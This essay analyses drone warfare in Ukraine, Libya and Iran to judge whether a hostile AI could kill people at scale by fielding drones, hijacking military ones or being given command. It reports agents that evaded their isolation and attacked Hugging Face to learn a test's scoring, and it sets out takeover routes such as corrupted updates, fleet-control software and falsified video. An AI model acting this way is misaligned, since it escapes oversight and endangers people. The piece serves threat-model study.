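Both armies now describe a "kill zone" along the front, where drones attack almost anything that moves. Early in 2026, Ukraine's kill zone reached 15 to 20 kilometres into Russian-held territory, according to 112.ua's *FPV Drones Account for Over 80% of Russian Casualties*. Most of the killing happens much closer to the front line. In autumn 2026, hits by Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces were on average 3.55 kilometres deep, though a few were more than 2,500 kilometres away.

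Russia has extended the reach of its FPV drones by fitting satellite terminals to them and to larger drones, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Russia uses these drones in a campaign against supply routes and other targets up to 100 or 120 kilometres behind the front.

Russia now sends few tanks into the zone, and its infantry often attack on foot or on motorcycles. Between 60 and 70 per cent of these attackers are killed or wounded before they reach Ukrainian lines or fire a shot, according to reports cited by Euromaidan Press. Drone operators face much less risk. The Unmanned Systems Forces lost 82 soldiers in the three months in which they reported more than 50,000 Russian casualties.

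Even so, drones have not destroyed the Russian army. Zelensky said in March 2026 that Ukraine was eliminating as many soldiers each month as Russia conscripted, but that the Russian force in Ukraine was still growing. The Latvian intelligence service thought drones made a strategic breakthrough by either side less likely.

Long-range drones reach cities but kill far fewer people per machine. Russia used 850 Shahed-type drones in just over a day on 14 and 15 October 2026, and all Russian attacks in that period killed at least 17 people (Heins, 2026, *Russian attacks kill at least 17, injure 67 across Ukraine*). Even if drones caused all of those deaths, that is 50 drones per known death. Ukraine shoots down most such drones, and many of the rest are aimed at power stations and railways. The raids do great damage, but people who hear the siren have time to take shelter.

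### The position that robots took

On 13 April 2026 Zelensky announced that Ukraine had for the first time in the war captured a Russian position using only ground robots and flying drones. He said the Russian soldiers there had surrendered and Ukraine had lost nobody. Ukraine had already attacked without infantry in December 2024, so only the capture was new.

Very little else is public. Zelensky did not disclose the position's location or size, according to eWeek's *Ukraine Captures Russian Position Using Only Robots in Historic First*, and he did not say how many soldiers had surrendered. A position can be anything from a trench with three men in it to a fortified village. Experts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026) thought the announcement was mainly public relations, which is plausible because he made it in a speech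 to arms manufacturers.

No soldiers accompanied the machines, but The Decoder stresses that "unmanned" does not mean "autonomous". People steered the machines from beyond the reach of the defenders' rifles, and Ukraine has apparently not published how many. An FPV drone crew usually has a pilot and a navigator, and ground robots normally need drivers, so a reasonable guess for a small assault is a dozen people, perhaps more than the infantry squad they replaced.

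The capture also depended on the Russians surrendering. Soldiers surrender to a robot because they expect the people controlling it to let them live. They would have no reason to surrender to an AI known to be killing everyone, so the robots would have to clear each trench by force.

Ground robots mostly do support work. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) warns against reading too much into that capture and predicts that, for the foreseeable future, robots will matter more in supporting roles than as replacements for infantry. Support work is growing quickly. Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, including supply runs and evacuations of the wounded, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026).

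### Libya and Iran

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts reported that forces allied with Libya's government in Tripoli had used drones in 2020 to hunt retreating fighters loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel said the weapons included the Turkish Kargu-2, which it called a lethal autonomous weapon, programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. Newspapers around the world took this to mean that a machine had killed people autonomously for the first time.

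The panel did not show that a Kargu-2 had selected its own target in any particular attack, or that such an attack had killed anybody. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone strikes only when an operator tells it to, although the company had advertised an "autonomous hit" feature. Without the drone's records or an account from someone who operated it, outsiders cannot determine whether it chose its own targets.

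A more recent case may be clearer. Fully autonomous Russian drones killed three people in an attack in July 2026, according to Nick Turse's introduction to Gordon's *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026). Even if the weapons in both cases chose their own targets, such weapons have caused only a tiny part of the known deaths from drones. Human-operated drones account for nearly everything in the Ukrainian statistics.

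Turse writes that in the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian attack drones and ballistic missiles defeated American countermeasures and caused a massive increase in US casualties in the Middle East. He describes these raids as more modest than Ukraine's, which send hundreds of drones at a time. Iran's success suggests that a rich military with modern defences can still lose people to fairly small attacks. But Iran fired missiles as well as drones, so it is hard to say how much of the harm the drones did.

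### Why millions of drones have not killed a population

As of June, Russia was on course to launch 3.8 million FPV drones in 2026, and Ukraine was launching 50 per cent more. The Russian casualties that Ukraine attributes to drones this year equal about 0.2 per cent of Russia's population. Cheap drones have killed enormous numbers of trained soldiers, but killing a large part of a country's population would be a much larger task.

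Part of the reason is that neither side uses its drones mainly for that purpose. Russia attacks civilians with drones, but it sends most of its FPVs against Ukrainian positions, and most of Ukraine's hits are on equipment. A hostile AI could aim every drone at people. In June 2026 Ukraine launched roughly 450,000 FPV drones and recorded 200,218 hits, or a little over two drones per hit. If every hit had been on a person, each casualty would have taken two or three drones instead of 17. Civilians also lack the jammers that brought down so many of Jajcay's drones, so an attacker might need even fewer drones per casualty in the first hours.

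A drone attack on a city would probably become less effective over time, because people would go indoors, much as soldiers survive in dugouts. Many of the soldiers in Ukraine's count were crossing open ground under orders, and new ones took their place each month. Jajcay writes that videos of drones flying into buildings show rare exceptions, partly because a drone tends to lose its radio link near the ground when a hill or tall building is in the way. An AI could avoid that problem by running software on the drone itself, but the drone would still have to get through walls and closed doors. People in shelter would eventually need food and water, so hiding works better against a short attack than against a siege.

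Range would limit an AI as much as it limits an army. An average strike depth of 3.55 kilometres is enough against a nearby enemy, but most people in any country live far from a front line. To reach them with short-range drones, an attacker would need launch sites near every city, stocked before the attack or supplied during it. An AI that took over drones already stored around a country would have solved part of this problem. Satellite links could help it steer drones from a distance, as they have helped Russia, but the company or government that runs the satellites could cut the connection.

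Bad weather would also hinder an AI's drones, as it does those flown by people. On 13 November 2026 Russian troops attacked under fog, and the Unmanned Systems Forces' daily count of soldiers hit fell from 688 to 437, according to *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026). In January, fog and blizzards helped to cut the monthly count by 22 per cent, though Brovdi also cited a drop in Russian attacks. Winter nights in Ukraine last 14 hours, and in Jajcay's time few FPV drones could see in the dark, and those that could cost twice as much. Better cameras would help an AI at night, but high winds and snow would still ground small drones, giving its victims time to move or to attack its launch sites.

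The shortage of pilots is the limit an AI would escape most easily. Ukraine's basic course takes about five weeks, pilots can need months to become very good, and even experienced pilots routinely fly into trees and power lines. An AI that could fly well would need no course and could run more copies of itself. This is a large advantage, since Russia and Ukraine compete to recruit people for their drone units and each tries to kill the other's crews. In January Ukraine reported destroying more than a thousand Russian launch points.

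Flying is only one of the jobs in drone warfare, however. Russia's drone forces have 87,000 troops, and some of them drive the drones to the front, charge and arm them, and work out why one in four won't take off. Ground robots already do some of the carrying, but people still load them.

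## How well can drones and robots fight without human operators?

Drones can already fly without satellite signals, recognise a vehicle and attack it with nobody at the controls. They can't yet do this reliably in all the conditions that human pilots handle, which is one reason Russia and Ukraine still recruit so many pilots. A hostile AI could supply some of the missing skill, but only if it stayed in contact with its drones or put enough of its ability on board them.

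### What software does and what people still do

Fortune (2025) reports that Russian jammers have sent drones in Ukraine off course or brought them down, and that many American drones haven't been able to carry out their missions there. But the V-BAT, a surveillance drone from the American company Shield AI, passed Ukrainian jamming tests in 2024 after eight months of changes. Shield AI says V-BATs flew more than 35 missions in 2025 and identified more than 200 Russian targets.

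Without satellite signals, a drone can estimate its position by using motion sensors or comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored pictures. Small errors in the motion sensors add up, so their estimate slowly drifts. The camera can correct the drift unless fog or fresh snow hides the landmarks.

Guiding the last stretch of an attack is easier for software than recognising a target, because a pilot has already marked the target and the software only has to follow it. To recognise a target itself, the software has to match the camera image against categories it learned from earlier pictures. The US Army calls its version of target recognition "aided", and it assists soldiers rather than replacing them. Lafontaine (2025), in *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, describes it as a way for a squad to detect targets faster.

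People also decide where to send a drone and whether to attack, and they may notice that a target is a decoy or a man trying to surrender. CSIS calls fully autonomous warfare an aspiration for Ukraine and considers human oversight of attacks critical. It found significant progress in partial autonomy, particularly in the air. Ground robots have a harder job because a ditch, a coil of wire or deep mud can end their mission, while a flying drone crosses mostly empty space.

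### Weapons that choose their own targets

Some weapons chose their own targets long before the current boom in AI. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, can find and attack radars whose positions nobody knew at launch (InternetUA, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль*, 2026). A radar broadcasts a strong and distinctive signal, which makes it much easier to identify than a vehicle that isn't transmitting and has to be found by camera.

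Russia's V2U combat drone appears to fight without a human operator. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found computers powerful enough to run AI software for perception and decisions, but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drones, according to CSIS. In combat, V2Us flew through jammed areas, selected targets independently and seemed to coordinate with one another using visual markings. The missing parts are strong evidence that nobody was steering, but they don't show how well the drones chose targets. CSIS notes that Russia kept developing and using V2Us despite civilian casualties.

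Another Russian drone apparently failed to reach the target it had chosen. On 6 July 2026 a small winged drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and crashed into a wall, and its debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators studied the wreckage from this and several other attacks and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI pick the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. This is probably the July attack that Turse counted as fully autonomous.

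A Swedish test went better, under much easier conditions. In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered range, found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it, according to the technology site TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026). The arms company BAE Systems supplied the drone. The software came from a firm with 15 employees in 2025 that NATO had chosen for its innovation accelerator, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025).

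People had drawn the map the drone relied on, defined the mission, set limits on what the software could do and pressed the start button. InternetUA reports that a pilot stood by with a working link throughout but never had to intervene. A map probably makes the task much easier, because the software has fewer places to search and so fewer chances to make a mistake.

*From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the software company Scaleout's own account, appears to describe the same demonstration, although it names a different drone. It was -18°C, and heavy fog made objects harder to recognise. A small model on the drone's own computer reacted in about 30 milliseconds. The listed targets were three kinds of military vehicle. Scaleout warns that camouflage or new kinds of target will make such a model less accurate over time, so somebody has to keep retraining it.

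This is impressive for such a small company. But one reported strike on a test range isn't enough to estimate how often the drone would fail, and nobody there was trying to fool it or shoot it down.

### Could general-purpose AI replace the pilot?

Scaleout's software recognizes a few kinds of vehicle and little else. A general-purpose model can reason about situations it wasn't trained for, so it is the obvious candidate to replace a pilot's judgement. The November 2026 GovAI paper assesses how feasible this is today, using human drone operators as the standard. It then forecasts when models as good as today's best could run on the drones themselves.

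GovAI concludes that general-purpose models do not yet have the abilities or speed to match human operators. Small, specialised models react quickly but can't handle many of the complex tasks and decisions on a real battlefield. Large models can make complex decisions that depend on context, but they have not yet been shown to do so reliably when conditions vary. They are also too slow for many of the fast tasks in flying a drone.

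The drone in Scaleout's account flew at roughly 20 metres a second, so it covered about 60 centimetres in the 30 milliseconds its software took to react. If a large model took two seconds to interpret a picture and respond, the same drone would travel 40 metres. That might be acceptable for choosing which road to search, but it would be too slow for avoiding a tree or following a motorcycle.

General-purpose models are getting better at this kind of work. *Le dernier modèle d'OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra became the first model to pass a drone benchmark from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models on practical tasks. The main ability reported was operating a drone autonomously to keep watch on people. This fits GovAI's more cautious finding, because surveillance usually gives a model more time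 to reason than an attack does, and a benchmark has no enemy trying to interfere.

Memory and power also limit the AI that a drone can run on board. A large model is a huge set of numbers that a computer must hold in memory while the model runs. CSET's *Onboard AI Constraints and Limitations*, an older study, explains that chips designed for onboard use do orders of magnitude fewer calculations than those in data centres. Most of the best chips also use far more power than a small device can supply, and the bigger battery they would need is too heavy for a small drone. GovAI therefore expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first on drones that rely on computers elsewhere, and on small numbers of large, expensive machines. Small mass-produced drones would have more limited abilities of their own.

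CRA's *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a report on the future of drone computing, gives a more optimistic assessment. It finds that ordinary commercial drones can already reliably carry out missions involving complex computation, thanks to better batteries and more efficient processors. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because CRA is considering uses such as farming, where nobody jams the drone, and because a processor can run useful AI efficiently without being able to run a frontier model.

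### Why fitting on board is only part of the problem

GovAI estimates that systems as capable as today's frontier models won't fit on most drones until at least one to three years after its paper's publication, which means late 2027 to late 2029 at the earliest. The estimate assumes that current hardware limits persist and that models with a given level of performance keep shrinking at the present rate. A breakthrough in chips or model compression would bring the date forward.

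The estimate covers only when a drone could physically carry such a model. The model might still run too slowly, since a small chip takes longer to do the same calculations, and it would be no more reliable in the air than in a data centre. An army that put an expensive chip on every FPV drone would usually lose the chip on the first flight. That might be worthwhile against a tank, but the army would lose much of the advantage of using a cheap weapon.

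GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots for the foreseeable future while preparing for rapid progress. It also wants the Pentagon to develop tests of whether autonomous systems meet human standards of decision-making in harsh conditions. Steckler (2026), a GovAI researcher writing for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that trust will determine how widely armed forces use AI, and that carelessly handing it lethal decisions could endanger soldiers and discourage adoption. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, considers delay the greater danger. He argues that Russia and China are already building machines that need no satellite navigation, data links or even instructions, while Western forces buy systems that will fail once the enemy cuts the link.

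A hostile AI would have less reason to wait until people trusted the software. If it controlled the drones directly, it could use software that crashed a third of the time, provided it had enough drones to absorb the losses. If it worked through an army, the soldiers would have to trust the system for as long as the AI needed them.

AI companies' policies also create some of the obstacles that armies face. Frontier AI companies keep the inner workings of their models private and use safeguards to prevent misuse. According to GovAI, this makes it harder for drone developers to write military software with these models or adapt them using military data. The companies also put little effort into making models small enough to run outside data centres, and they may fear that an enemy would steal a model deployed in a combat zone. A misaligned frontier model that had escaped its developer's control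 would face none of these restrictions. It could write drone software itself and train smaller models to fly the drones.

A hostile AI would still need data from real flights. GovAI recommends that the Pentagon set up programmes to collect and share it, which suggests that developers don't have enough. An AI working inside an army could get recordings of real missions, while one in hiding would have to rely largely on simulations and published data. Chips would be less of a problem, since the most widely used kind, Nvidia's Jetson, is already used in Russia and China.

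### A strong model far away or a weaker one on board

An AI directing a large force could try to fly every drone from a data centre. Ukraine launched about 15,000 FPV drones a day in June 2026. If each flew for 20 minutes, an average of about 200 were in the air at any time. A few hundred copies of a sufficiently fast AI could in principle have flown them all, and a few thousand would probably have covered the busiest hours. A surprise attack that put every drone in the air at once would need far more copies.

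An AI would find it harder to connect its copies to drones than to make the copies. Each drone would have to send live pictures to the data centre and receive commands with little delay, over a link that people could jam or switch off. The links might work well at first, but badly once people understood what was happening. Cutting the power to one data centre could also disable thousands of AI pilots at once, a weakness that an army of human pilots doesn't have. An AI could spread its copies over several sites, but each site would need electricity and a network connection.

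Running the software on the drone avoids these problems but creates others. A drone out of contact can't report what it has found or receive new orders. If its target has moved, it has to search using only its onboard capabilities. If an AI put a very capable model on every drone, its enemies could also recover copies from the wreckage and study them for weaknesses.

GovAI expects armed forces to combine the two approaches, and an AI probably would too. A large model could study the whole battle and assign areas and tasks every few minutes, while small models flew the drones and reacted to images from their cameras. The large model's slowness would then matter less. A brief loss of contact would cause little disruption, but a long one would leave many separate machines following old instructions.

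Drones that kept attacking after losing contact would be more useful to an AI that wanted to exterminate people than to one that wanted to control them. A threat works only if the people who give in are spared, so an AI that wanted control would have to be able to call off an attack. Its drones would also have to spare its own workers and machines, and small onboard models are worst at that sort of judgement.

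### How large tested swarms are

The number of drones in a swarm varies greatly with the type of test. On 13 January 2026, the software company Auterion held a live-fire demonstration at a military range in Florida in which one operator used three armed drones to hit three targets at the same time. The company called it a world first for small drones, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test*. The operator set the objectives, and the software navigated, kept the drones in formation and out of each other's way, and guided the final approach, according to The Defense Post's *Auterion Tests One-to-Many Strike With Combat Drone Swarm*. An Auterion executive told Resilience Media that the company had also demonstrated swarms of 22 drones with the US Marine Corps.

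Карпенко (2026) gives larger numbers in *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием*, a summary of a Times article written for a Russian state outlet. At least six European defence companies have successfully tested systems that let one person control 18 drones. American contractors have demonstrated autonomous networks of more than 100, though such a demonstration need not involve weapons or an opponent. The Pentagon is working on a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500, but that figure is still a plan. Marcel "Otto" Yon, head of the German company Autonomous Teaming, describes 10,000 fully autonomous drones as a wholly new kind of military power that may come later.

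In its latest announcement, on 19 November 2026, the Pentagon reported progress on its Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement contains no figures. Companies have been competing to develop the software since January, and the Pentagon will publish the results when the competition ends. A naval officer on the project stressed that the software puts the operator at the centre.

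A drone swarm can take years to get from demonstration to delivery. Norway's defence research institute (FFI) first flew its Valkyrie swarm in 2020, military personnel tested it during a winter exercise in 2024, and the army received it after that, according to FFI's *The Army has received its first swarm drones*.

Coordination gets harder as a swarm grows. If every drone exchanged messages with every other, a swarm of *n* drones would need *n*(*n* − 1)/2 connections. That is 153 for 18 drones, 4,950 for 100 and 124,750 for 500. Swarms need fewer connections if engineers divide them into groups or have each drone communicate only with its neighbours. But each drone then has less information about what the rest of the force is doing, and two groups may attack the same target.

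But an attacker can use drones in large numbers without a swarm. In June, Ukraine's separate crews launched an average of about 625 FPV drones an hour, more than the Pentagon hopes to put in its largest swarm. An AI with a copy of itself for each drone would need a swarm even less, though limited radio capacity and the risk of collisions would affect its drones as much as anyone else's.

### Does attacking civilians take less autonomy?

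The best support for Choussat's claim that indiscriminate killing needs less capable software is GovAI's expectation that armies will field less robust systems where mistakes matter less, for example in places with no civilians or friendly troops. An attacker that doesn't care who it kills could use software that an army would reject. Russia has kept using the V2U despite the civilians it has hit, which suggests that accepting a lower standard brings such weapons into service sooner.

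How much an attacker would gain from lowering the standard is less clear, because drones also fail for reasons other than poor judgement. Human pilots flew the drones in Jajcay's sorties, and most of the failures came from jamming and faulty warheads. Onboard software would help with jammed control links but not with faulty warheads. The drone in Zaporizhzhia seems to have failed at flying, since it hit a wall on the way to a petrol station, a large, stationary target. It still killed three people, which an indiscriminate attacker might have counted as a success, but an attacker can't plan a large campaign around such accidents.

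The difference between the two tasks would also shrink once people had gone indoors, because the software would then have to find its way around buildings and work out which ones were occupied, which armies already struggle to do when they fight in cities. Software much weaker than a frontier model might therefore be enough for a massacre, but a campaign lasting weeks against people in hiding would need many of the abilities that drones still lack in combat.

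## Could an AI take over existing military drones by hacking?

A hostile AI that hijacked an army's drones would not have to build or buy its own. But news stories about "hacked" drones often confuse four kinds of interference. An intruder can disrupt a drone, misdirect it, read its data or command it to attack, and only the last lets the intruder use the drone against a target it chooses.

### Disrupting, misdirecting, reading and commanding

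Disrupting a drone is usually the easiest attack. A jammer can drown out signals without decoding them, so it only has to be strong enough and close enough. The drone may then crash, turn back or continue on its own, and the attacker has little control over which.

Misdirecting a drone by spoofing is harder, because the false navigation signals have to pass for real ones. A drone that checks its position with a camera or motion sensors is even harder to fool. Spoofing can change where the drone goes, but it doesn't let the attacker pick a target or release a missile.

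Armies protect a drone's data with encryption, which scrambles it so that only someone with the right key can read it. Jammers and false navigation signals can't break encryption. To read the data, an attacker has to obtain the key, find a mistake in how the army uses the encryption, or get into a computer that holds the data in readable form.

Commanding a drone is even harder than receiving information from it, because the drone must accept the attacker's orders as its owner's. The attacker also has to know what form the orders take and what the aircraft is doing at the time. Flying a drone and firing its weapons may need separate permissions. The attacker then has to stay in control while the owner tries to get the drone back or shoot it down.

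This order of difficulty assumes that the owner has taken ordinary precautions. Reading unencrypted data, for example, can be easier than jamming.

An attacker can also kill people by misdirecting a drone, without taking full command of it. A one-way attack drone carries its explosives from takeoff, so it may blow up wherever false signals lead it. But an AI could do this only with drones that somebody had already launched, and it couldn't steer them accurately at people. Russia used at least 50 such drones per known death in its aimed raids of October 2026, and misdirected drones would probably kill fewer people per drone.

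### What intruders have gained so far

In December 2009, American officials confirmed that Iranian-backed fighters in Iraq had captured live video from US drones with software that cost $25.95. Lawrence Journal-World's *Insurgents intercepted drone spy video feeds* reports that soldiers had found the recordings on fighters' laptops. Officials had no evidence that the fighters could jam or control the aircraft. Dale Meyerrose, a former intelligence official who had worked on the drones in the 1990s, said there had been no hacking, because the aircraft were broadcasting a signal that anyone could pick up.

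Members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff discussed the weakness in 2004 and 2005, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Pentagon plays down security breach with US drones* (De Luce, 2009). They were thinking of Russia and China and assumed that insurgents couldn't exploit it. The military started to fix the problem only after it found the captured video. A known flaw can therefore stay open for five years if its owner underestimates who might exploit it, and few people in 2004 would have considered an AI.

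In September 2011 the US Air Force found malware (malicious software) at Creech, a base in Nevada from which crews flew drones over Afghanistan and elsewhere. Most of what is public about the incident comes from the Air Force, which wanted to reassure people. Air Force Space Command's *Malware Did Not Affect U.S. Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (2011) describes a common program for stealing login details that could not transmit video or damage files. The malware had infected computers that supported the drones' ground control system. The pilots flew the aircraft through a separate system, and the Air Force said its control of them was "never in question".

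No one has reported that the intruder, if there was one, gained anything. General Robert Kehler, who led US Strategic Command, said the malware came "from the wild" and probably arrived when somebody changed a hard drive by hand, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus*. Crews used removable drives to carry maps and mission videos between computers, according to a Wired report described in *US Air Force calls drone fleet virus a 'nuisance'* (2011).

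The separation between the two systems seems to have worked. But the infected network was also supposed to be isolated, and ordinary malware not aimed at it still got in. A program written for that base might have done more. People were also slow to report the infection. According to Brookings, a source involved in running Air Force networks said nobody had told them about it, and local staff spent weeks trying to fix it themselves. The Air Force instead says a central unit detected the malware and told the base.

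The most disputed case is Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011. Iranian media first suggested that Iran had shot it down. Later that day, the Fars news agency quoted a military official who said an electronic warfare unit had taken control of it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011). An Iranian engineer then said that Iran had tricked the drone into landing in the wrong country, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*.

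American officials blamed a malfunction, although they couldn't explain how Iran had obtained the aircraft intact. Goldsmith (2011) doubted the engineer's story in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* and quoted an official who called it "ludicrous". Even if the story is true, Iran misdirected one unarmed aircraft and did not order an attack. Iranian lawmakers later said they were in the final steps of breaking the drone's "secret code", so Iran apparently couldn't yet read everything on board when it got the aircraft.

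The known interference with drones in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026 includes a huge amount of jamming. Owners have lost many drones to jamming, but it has not given the enemy weapons it could fire. Either army would benefit enormously from using the other's drones against it, yet both still put great effort into jammers, nets and interceptors. This suggests that neither can take over drones routinely, but it is only indirect evidence, because an army that could do it would try to keep it secret.

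### What official tests have found

Tests by friendly hackers are more worrying than the public cases. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed tests the US military ran on its own weapons between 2012 and 2017. Nearly all the major weapons tested had flaws an enemy could have used to undermine their missions. Using fairly simple tools, the testers quickly took full or partial control of weapon systems. One two-person team got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day.

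Another team took over the operators' terminals, so it could see what they saw and manipulate the system. A third team made a message appear on users' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue. Testers had earlier found 20 flaws in one system, but the programme's managers had fixed only one of them, and testers used the same flaws to take control again.

The operators often failed to notice the attacks. One team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it made no attempt to hide. When a team deliberately restarted one system, the operators didn't suspect an attack because the system often crashed by itself. In another case, a warning light was on so often that operators had stopped paying attention to it.

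The audit doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same to weapons in service. The systems were still in development, so their makers could fix the flaws before soldiers received the systems. Some managers thought the tests were unrealistic. At least one system kept out remote attackers, but not people with authorised or physical access. GAO also doesn't say how many of the systems were drones, or whether any tester could have fired a weapon.

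In other ways the audit may understate the problem. The tests were short and left out the most advanced methods, whereas a determined enemy could spend months or years on one weapon. GAO also looked mainly at programmes with development costs above $480 million. Cheap drones would rarely meet that threshold, and a company selling a $500 drone has little money to spend on its security.

More recent results are mixed. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, assessed whether 12 military systems could survive the threats they would face. Six could, two could in part, and four could not, mainly because of weaknesses against cyberattack. Only 30 per cent of systems had passed over the previous nine years, but 12 systems are too few to establish an improvement. The office's cyber testers were also not allowed to test some networks and subsystems.

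Fewer people now check these weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to shrink from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast tracks for new weapons. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the cuts limit how deeply and widely the office can examine weapons. Commanders may not understand the risks that testers find. McKeown, a Pentagon official, said in 2025 that he didn't think commanders really grasped what weapons' cyber weaknesses meant for their missions, according to Breaking Defense.

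### How good AI is at breaking in

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released to selected organisations in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws. It finds the model's practical gain in discovering flaws less clear. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. By June Anthropic had a modestly better successor, Mythos 5.

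AI agents have also carried out a large intrusion that nobody asked for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents worked out a way to communicate with one another, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how a test they were taking would be scored.

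Neither result involved weapons. Epoch AI's evidence came from software benchmarks and companies checking their own code, and the OpenAI agents broke into a civilian company's servers. A server is online all day, and an AI can often practise on a copy of its software. A military drone may be switched off in a crate or reachable only by radio from nearby. Its software may be secret, and a failed attempt to control it could make it crash.

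Still, the testers in GAO's audit didn't need exceptional skill. A frontier model may already know enough to hack a badly protected weapon. If so, its main problem would be reaching one. AI agents could also work on many systems at once and wait a long time for an opening.

AI is finding software flaws faster than armed forces can repair their weapons. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded serious flaws in May 2026 at more than three times their 2025 rate. Companies can often fix a website within days, but one weapons programme told GAO that it could need months to test security fixes it was supposed to install within 21 days, because a faulty fix might be catastrophic in an aircraft or missile. Some weapons in the field have to return to particular places to get new software. Once a fix is published, attackers can use it to work out where the flaw is in any system that doesn't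 have the fix yet. Until armed forces install fixes faster, AI tools that find flaws will probably protect commercial software better than they protect weapons.

### How many drones could an intruder use?

Even a perfect hack would give an AI control of only the drones that were ready to fight. At Ukraine's rate of launches in June 2026, an average of roughly 200 of its FPV drones were in the air at any time. Suppose an AI seized all of them at once and needed two or three for each casualty, the fewest that Ukraine's figures suggest. It would kill or wound 70 to 100 people, most of them near the front line, before the batteries ran out.

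Most other drones would be in storage, where people would have to charge or fuel them, arm them and carry them outside. A hacker can't do any of that over a network. In peacetime, armed forces normally store explosives separately from the aircraft that carry them. A takeover would therefore be most dangerous during a war or a military alert, when crews had already prepared many drones.

The variety of drones would also slow an intruder, because a flaw in one type might be absent from the next. After the interceptions in Iraq, the Pentagon had to upgrade at least 600 drones and thousands of ground stations to encrypt their video, and a defence official warned that the work would take a long time. The Pentagon owned the equipment, knew how it worked and could send technicians to it. A hacker would have none of those advantages. An AI could study many types in parallel, but it would still have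 to gain access to each one.

Some drones, such as traditional Shaheds and the V2Us that Ukrainians examined, have no control link to attack once they are in the air. To take over a fibre-optic drone, an intruder would have to get into the control post on the ground. As armies make drones more independent to escape jamming, they also make them harder to hijack in flight. Intruders then have more reason to attack the software and target data loaded before launch.

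Separate networks offer less protection than their owners tend to think. Several programme officials told GAO that their weapons were safer because they typically had no direct connection to the internet, but a weapon may connect to other equipment, such as an electrical system, that is online. GAO also warns that people can carry malware into an isolated system on a storage device, as seems to have happened at Creech.

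Military technology is becoming more uniform in some respects, which could make a mass takeover easier. Many American weapons contain commercial or open-source software and inherit its flaws. Drone makers in several countries use the same Nvidia chips. The Pentagon also wants software for directing mixed fleets, which would have to translate orders for every machine in them. An intruder who took control of that software would have much less need to learn how each type of drone works.

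Remote updates could spread an intrusion further. If an attacker corrupted an update at its source, the owner might install it on thousands of drones and notice nothing until the attacker chose to act. DOT&E recommends that testers examine the security of the places where the military's software is written and of their suppliers. The slow testing that delays security fixes also gives people time to catch a bad update.

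Soldiers would still have to launch the drones after a corrupted update. In June Ukraine launched about 625 FPV drones an hour. If all of them turned on people and the crews took a full hour to realise and stop launching, there might be 200 to 300 casualties at the same favourable rate. A larger force launching all its drones together could suffer many more casualties, but killing on the scale of a city would take far more drones than Ukraine has in the air at any one time.

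An AI might avoid some of these limits by deceiving people instead of seizing their machines. In 2004 American officers worried that an enemy might alter drone video and feed it to commanders. If an AI could change what soldiers saw on their screens, the soldiers might fuel, arm and launch drones against people it had chosen, believing they were attacking the enemy. Reports of dead civilians or comrades would soon expose the deception, so it would work better for a few attacks than for a long campaign.

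Breaking in from outside is also the hardest way for an AI to gain access. GAO found that one system stopped remote attackers but not insiders, and an AI that an army had installed in its command software would already have insider access.

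## Could an AI be given command of weapons by the armed forces that own them?

Armed forces already use frontier models to help prepare attacks, but there is no public evidence that any military lets a model order attacks on its own. If a military did, its crews would charge, arm and launch the AI's drones as part of their job.

### What frontier models do for armed forces

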